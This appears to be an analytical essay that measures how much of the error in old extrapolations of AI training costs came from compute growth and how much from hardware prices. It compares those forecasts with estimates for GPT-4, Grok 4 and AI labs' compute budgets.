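The bill is the amount of compute multiplied by its price per unit, so taking logarithms turns the error into a sum in which each factor has a definite share. Suppose a forecaster expects a bill of $1 billion and the real bill is $1 million, because the forecast was 100 times too high for compute and 10 times too high for price. Two of the three factors of ten come from compute and one comes from price, so hardware accounts for a third of the error.

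"Price" covers everything that changes how much computation a dollar buys, including chips, utilisation and sellers' margins. The inputs below come from published estimates, and the gaps and shares are new calculations from them. None of the forecasters expected anyone to pay the extrapolated bills, which matters for judging the forecasts but not for identifying which input was wrong.

### A $27 trillion training run

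At the end of 2021, the trend stood at just over a million petaflop/s-days. Doubling every 3.4 months for the next 54 months multiplies that by 2^(54 ÷ 3.4), or about 60,000. The largest run of mid-2026 would then take 60 billion petaflop/s-days (5.2 × 10^30 FLOP) and cost $27 trillion at $450 per petaflop/s-day.

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 5.8 million petaflop/s-days. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the run took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. One method multiplied the hours by an hourly rent of $1.90 to $2.20, and the other added the chips' depreciation during the run to the cost of electricity.

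| | Trend in mid-2026 | Grok 4 | Gap | Factors of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (petaflop/s-days) | 60 billion | 5.8 million | 10,400 times | 4.0 |
| Price per petaflop/s-day | $450 | $85 | 5.3 times | 0.7 |
| Cost | $27 trillion | $490 million | 55,000 times | 4.7 |

Hardware accounts for about 15% of the error. Correcting only the price of compute would have lowered the bill to $5 trillion, still 10,000 times what Grok 4 cost. Correcting only the amount of compute would have lowered it to $2.6 billion, which Lohn and Musser would have considered affordable for a state.

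The 15% figure for hardware's share is uncertain, partly because xAI's public statements are vague and Epoch AI had to guess how much larger Grok 4's training was than Grok 3's. The cost estimate depends on chip-hours, so an error in the FLOP figure would change how the gap is split between compute and price, but not the total. Hardware's share would fall to 9% if Grok 4 took half as many operations as estimated, because each would have cost twice as much, and would rise to 22% if it took twice as many.

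Utilisation also complicates the comparison, since the $450 price assumes full speed. Grok 4's figures imply that xAI achieved 57% of the H100's peak 16-bit rate. That is high compared with the 41% Meta reported for Llama 3, so xAI may have done some of the work in 8-bit arithmetic. At 57% utilisation, the assumed price would have been $789 instead of $450, and the price gap would widen from 5.3-fold to 9.3-fold.

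Other companies may have completed larger runs by mid-2026 without publishing their size, but the total capacity of a laboratory sets a rough upper limit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the largest user among five leading developers, had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. If OpenAI had used all of them for one six-month run at 40% utilisation, the run would have reached about 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP. OpenAI added chips during 2026, but it also used about half of its 2025 capacity to serve customers, so a run this large is very unlikely.

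The next table gives hardware's share of the error for three sizes of run and three ways of comparing prices. The $166 is the cost of a petaflop/s-day on a rented H100 in October 2026.

| Largest run by mid-2026 | Compute gap (factors of ten) | $450 against $166 | $450 against $85 | $789 against $85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (5 × 10^26 FLOP) | 4.0 | 10% | 15% | 19% |
| Five times Grok 4 | 3.3 | 12% | 18% | 23% |
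| OpenAI's whole fleet for six months | 2.7 | 14% | 21% | 27% |

Even with the assumptions most favourable to hardware, it explains only about a quarter of the error.

### Checking the price against GPT-4

GPT-4, released in March 2023, allows a check closer to the date of the forecast, and there are independent estimates of its cost. Epoch estimates that its training took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 231,000 petaflop/s-days. At $450 per petaflop/s-day, that would cost $104 million.

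Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, put the cost of GPT-4's final run at $40 million for hardware and energy. Their calculation for a single chip works as follows:

1. Take the purchase price, including a share of the server and network. Suppose it is $20,000.
2. Reduce it for the chip's age when training starts. They assumed that price-performance improves by 38% a year, so a year-old chip is worth 72% of its price, or about $14,500.
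3. Charge for further loss of value during training. At the same rate of progress, the chip loses value at 32% a year, which is 53 cents an hour.

In this method, faster hardware progress makes a run on today's chips more expensive, because those chips become obsolete sooner. If price-performance improves by 49% a year instead of 38%, the same hour costs 61 cents. A laboratory benefits from the progress only when it replaces its chips.

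Cottier and colleagues also estimated costs from rental prices, which roughly doubled the estimate for the average model. They thought this overstated what leading laboratories paid, since those laboratories own their chips or negotiate private rates. If the same ratio held for GPT-4, its rental cost would be about $80 million.

| Estimate for GPT-4's final run | Cost | Per petaflop/s-day | Size of the price error | Hardware's share of the total error |
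|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of value plus energy | $40 million | $173 | 2.6 times | 18% |
| Cloud rental | $80 million | $346 | 1.3 times | 6% |

For the last column, the compute gap is the 80-fold difference between GPT-4 and the run the trend would have produced in March 2023, which would have cost $8.3 billion. The assumed price was thus reasonable fourteen months after the forecast, but the extrapolated cost was 100 to 200 times too high.

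Lohn and Musser did much better with a specific model. They used a scaling law to estimate that a model with a hundred times GPT-3's parameters, which they called GPT-4, would take 450,000 petaflop/s-days of compute and cost $200 million. This estimate, based on engineering requirements, was about twice the compute the real GPT-4 took, while the trend line was wrong by a factor of 80. OpenAI has not confirmed GPT-4's size, so the close match may be partly luck.

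Cottier and colleagues estimated that buying the hardware for GPT-4 would have cost $800 million, twenty times the charge for the final run. Neither cost in the table is this upfront cost to OpenAI. Including experiments and other work on the model raised the hardware charge to $90 million. That excludes staff, who accounted for 29% to 49% of total development cost for the four models they studied. Forecasters who ask whether a company can afford a run therefore need to specify whether it must buy the hardware or only pay to use it.

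### Spending limits and company budgets

Carey allowed for falling prices, and his range can be compared with what happened. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero's final run cost about $3 million, or $1,600 per petaflop/s-day. The table applies his growth rates to the seven years from his essay to Grok 4.

| Change over seven years | Expected from Carey's rates | AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 17-million-fold rise | 3,100-fold rise |
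| Price per petaflop/s-day | 4- to 56-fold fall | 19-fold fall |
| Cost of the final run | 300,000- to 4.4-million-fold rise | 160-fold rise |

The actual price of computation was within his range. In his slow case, it would have fallen from $1,600 to about $420, and hardware would explain 16% of the error. In his fast case, it would have fallen to $29, well below the $85 that xAI paid, so his hardware assumption was too optimistic. His compute estimate was about 5,400 times too high in both cases.

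AlphaGo Zero was an unusually large experiment for its time, so growth measured from it understates the general trend. According to Epoch AI, training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Cottier and colleagues found growth of 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% range of 2.0 to 2.9.

Carey projected that the cost of a training run would reach $20 billion, his limit for a company, in 2022. GPT-4's final training run cost about a five-hundredth of that in 2023, and Grok 4 cost about a fortieth in 2025. If costs grew 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's level, they would reach $20 billion in 2028 and his $200 billion limit for a government in 2030. If they grew 2.4-fold a year, they would reach those limits in 2029 and 2032.

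More recent evidence suggests slower growth in the cost of single runs. *The price of the frontier*, Poleg's chart of Epoch's data to July 2026, shows that the most expensive known run still cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. The two growth rates above would put the cost at $4 billion to $10 billion.

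Even people inside the industry expected costs to rise faster. Cottier and colleagues report that in April 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a laboratory would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single training run that year. A year later, the largest run with a cost estimate had cost half as much, although a company could have spent more without disclosing it.

The runs still cost far less than Carey's limit, even though companies were spending more on computing than he had thought possible. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, roughly three times its 2025 spending. The 2026 figure is two and a half times what Carey allowed for one experiment, and OpenAI is much smaller than Amazon and Google, the companies he had in mind.

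Laboratories divide their compute budgets among many uses. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of documents shown to investors, that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training and $1.8 billion on serving its models to users. The final training run of GPT-4.5, a large language model, used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 an hour for each H100. Multiplying the geometric means of these ranges gives a cost of about $390 million, or 8% of the research and training budget. OpenAI spent most of the rest on experiments and unreleased models.

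Anthropic's accounts show the same priority for research. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.95 billion on compute, including $2.38 billion on serving paying customers and at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A run as expensive as Grok 4 would have cost about 8% of that $5.93 billion, and a $20 billion run would have used twenty months of spending at the same rate.

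Revenue explains why investors and lenders were willing to pay. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) reports from the prospectus that Anthropic's compute bill tripled to $7.33 billion in 2025, when the company had an operating loss of more than $8 billion on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. Its revenue then rose to $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and, by press reports, $16.8 billion in the third, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. At the third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in as much every three days as Grok 4 cost.

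Carey could not have known these figures, but he had recognised that the trend depended on how useful AI research proved. It proved useful enough to sell, so customers, and investors who expected more customers, helped pay for later training runs.

The total computing bill could still become unaffordable, even if no single training run does. The compute deals in Anthropic's filing add up to about $800 billion over ten years. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver the capacity, about one and a half times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Understanding AI points out that revenue growth slowed in that quarter and that Anthropic could struggle to meet its commitments if demand levels off. Anthropic can cancel some of the deals, including one with SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) for about $3.1 billion a month at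 full capacity.

### Hardware's share at slower growth

Hardware explains so little of these errors because the extrapolated compute was so far off. With a better growth rate, price would have accounted for more of the error. GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020. A forecaster could have expected the largest run to grow 4.2-fold or 5-fold a year for six years, the rates Epoch later measured, while keeping the price at $450.

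| Growth in compute per year | Largest run in 2026 | Cost at $450 | Cost at $85 | Hardware's share of the gap to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2-fold | 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP | $9 billion | $1.7 billion | 58% |
| 5-fold | 4.8 × 10^27 FLOP | $25 billion | $4.8 billion | 42% |

At fivefold growth, a constant price makes the run too expensive for any company by Carey's standard, while the lower price makes it look like a large but ordinary investment. Assuming a constant price made almost no difference to the $27 trillion bill, but it would have changed the conclusion of a more careful forecast.

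The same applies to forecasts made now. The full pace of Moore's law would have offset 14% of the exponential growth in OpenAI's trend. The table repeats that calculation with the 49% a year that Epoch AI has measured since 2023 and shows how long the cost of the largest run would take to rise from $490 million to $20 billion.

| Growth in compute per year | Share offset by hardware | Years at a constant price | Years with cheaper hardware |
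|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5-fold (OpenAI's trend) | 16% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 5-fold (frontier models since 2020) | 25% | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 3.6-fold (if runs stop getting longer) | 31% | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| 2.5-fold (the growth of AI chip sales) | 44% | 4.0 | 7.2 |

At the growth rate used in the old forecasts, cheaper hardware delays the limit by less than four months. The delay is about three years if the largest training runs grow only as fast as the supply of chips.

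### The cost of reaching a fixed score

Thompson and colleagues estimated the cost of reaching particular test scores, so their forecast has no growth rate to correct. Hardware's contribution is the part of the required improvement that falling prices can provide. If price-performance grows by 39% to 49% a year, a dollar buys 27 to 54 times as much computation after ten years, an increase of 1.4 to 1.7 orders of magnitude.

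The table compares this with the first target for each of their five tests. The extra computation comes from the more optimistic of the two curves they fitted.

| Test | Best error rate in 2020 | Target | Extra computation (factors of ten) | Provided by ten years of cheaper hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (SQuAD 1.1) | 4.6% | 2% | 2 | 72% to 87% |
| Image classification (ImageNet) | 11.5% | 5% | 5 | 29% to 35% |
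| Object detection (MS COCO) | 46.7% | 30% | 9 | 16% to 19% |
| Translation (English to French) | 54.4% | 30% | 11 | 13% to 16% |
| Finding names in text (CoNLL 2003) | 6.5% | 2% | 30 | 5% to 6% |

Assuming constant prices was therefore a serious mistake for question answering and a moderate one for ImageNet. For finding names in text, no plausible assumption about hardware would make much difference. That forecast still requires 30 further factors of ten, which suggests that the curve itself is a poor guide, perhaps because researchers had been using more computation on that test without getting much better results.

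Any claim about a fixed level of performance needs another term, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same score with fewer operations:

fall in cost = algorithmic progress × growth in computation per dollar

Thompson and colleagues estimated that algorithms improve tenfold every three years, which gives 3.3 factors of ten in a decade. Hardware adds 1.4 to 1.7, for a total of 4.8 to 5.1, close to the five that ImageNet requires. Under their estimate and the later record of prices, the $100 billion target would cost about $1 million to $2 million by 2030. Hardware would provide about a third of those factors of ten. Thompson and colleagues doubted that algorithms had improved this quickly for the most advanced systems, and they suggested that finding better algorithms might itself take more computation.

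Thompson later helped to measure the two kinds of progress separately. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, studied what users paid for language models between April 2024 and late 2025. Their method had five steps:

1. They multiplied the number of tokens that each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price on the market.
2. They removed every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price.
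3. They estimated how fast the price of a given score fell, and found a drop of 5- to 10-fold a year.
4. They repeated the estimate for open-weight models. Any company can run these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the hardware.
5. They divided the result by the fall in hardware prices, which left about threefold a year for algorithms.

If hardware improves by 49% a year and algorithms improve threefold a year, the cost of a given result falls by a factor of 4.5 each year (3 × 1.49), and hardware accounts for 27% of that fall on a logarithmic scale. A model that costs $100 million to train would cost $30 million three years later with better hardware alone, $3.7 million with better algorithms alone, and $1.1 million with both.

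The example assumes that training has become more efficient at the same rate as inference. This is uncertain because some methods help mainly with inference. For instance, a laboratory can train a small model to imitate a large one. The small model's answers cost less, but someone still has to train the large model. The rate also varies with the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores on GPQA-Diamond, a test of scientific knowledge, but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. For software engineering they had only 19 models, too few to rule out the possibility of no progress.

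Other estimates are much higher. Epoch AI reports that the cost of reaching a fixed score has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. Gundlach and colleagues get lower numbers partly because they measure the price of completing a test instead of the price per token. Newer models often cost less per token but generate many more tokens before they answer.

Total spending did not fall with these prices. Gundlach and colleagues found that running a typical new model on the benchmarks cost as much as before or more, because developers had moved to larger models and longer reasoning. Training bills also grew, as laboratories used cheaper hardware and better algorithms to reach higher scores. A forecast that a given result will become affordable can therefore be correct even while the cost of the best available model keeps rising.

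### Did the forecasters predict the slowdown?

The forecasters never expected a $27 trillion run. In all three forecasts, they treated the extrapolated bills as a sign that something would have to change, and Lohn and Musser wrote that growth "will probably slow rather than end abruptly". Growth in training compute did slow, from 11.5-fold a year to about fivefold. The forecasters were right on this central point, and a large error in the extrapolated bill supports their case because it shows how far actual events departed from a trend they had called unsustainable.

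The timing, however, doesn't fit the explanation that runs had become too expensive. Epoch dates the slowdown to around 2018. When OpenAI released GPT-3 two years later, a run on the trend line would have cost only $9.4 million at the prices Lohn and Musser used. OpenAI spent perhaps half that, and Carey had assumed a company could spend more than 2,000 times as much. A few million dollars was a larger expense for a laboratory in 2020 than in 2026, so cost may have played some part. But the trend broke long before it reached any limit in the forecasts. Epoch suggests that the difficulty of building large dedicated clusters was a cause. That is closer to the other two obstacles Lohn and Musser named, the supply of chips and the traffic between them.

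They also argued that because compute could not keep growing at the old rate, AI would need "a partial re-orientation away from the dominant strategy of the past decade", but this does not follow from the slowdown. They advised governments to invest in talented researchers instead of simply outspending rivals on computing power, and expected developers to move from training ever larger general models to adapting existing ones for particular uses. Thompson and colleagues similarly expected the cost of computing to push researchers towards methods that needed less of it.

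The argument also assumes that slower growth in compute would no longer be enough to drive rapid progress. Fivefold growth a year is slower than 11.5-fold, but it still multiplies compute by more than 3,000 in five years. Training Grok 4 took about 1,600 times as much compute as training GPT-3. Laboratories also kept outspending each other. OpenAI's total computing capacity grew 17-fold in 2024 and 2025, from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s to 1.74 million, according to Epoch AI.

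Progress did not slow down along with compute. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. The rate for models without this ability is 6 points a year.

Better algorithms may have made up for much of the lost growth in compute, although Lohn and Musser doubted that they could. They noted that matching AlexNet took 25 times fewer operations in 2018 than in 2012, an improvement of 1.7-fold a year. With compute growing 11.5-fold a year, effective compute would grow about 20-fold. Fivefold growth in compute and threefold progress in algorithms give 15-fold, which is not much less. The comparison is loose because the older algorithmic rate comes from training image classifiers and the newer one from running language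 models.

The forecasters' emphasis on algorithms was sound in this respect. They singled out mixture-of-experts models as a way to get more from the same compute, and DeepSeek and Nvidia later used them for their largest systems. Reasoning models are also an algorithmic advance. But these methods made compute more valuable, so laboratories bought more of it. The forecasters treated better algorithms mainly as a substitute for scale, but companies pursued both.

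The best evidence for a turn away from scale comes from the size of individual training runs. In late 2024, press reports claimed that companies were getting too little from larger pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says that GPT-4.5 disappointed many people when it appeared in February 2025, but argues that the race to scale up pretraining is not over. In the same month, xAI released Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. Grok 4 followed later that year, and more than a year after its release no one had published an estimate for a larger run.

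That gap may exist because companies stopped enlarging their biggest runs and used the extra chips for experiments, reasoning and customers, or because they trained larger models and kept the details private. Epoch AI often has too little information to calculate a closed model's compute, so it looks for candidates for the largest runs by comparing benchmark scores, a method that works less well as algorithms improve. If the largest runs have stopped growing, the forecasters were right that companies would look for progress elsewhere. But cost alone would be a weak explanation for the halt, because a run like Grok 4's would cost about 1% of what OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026.
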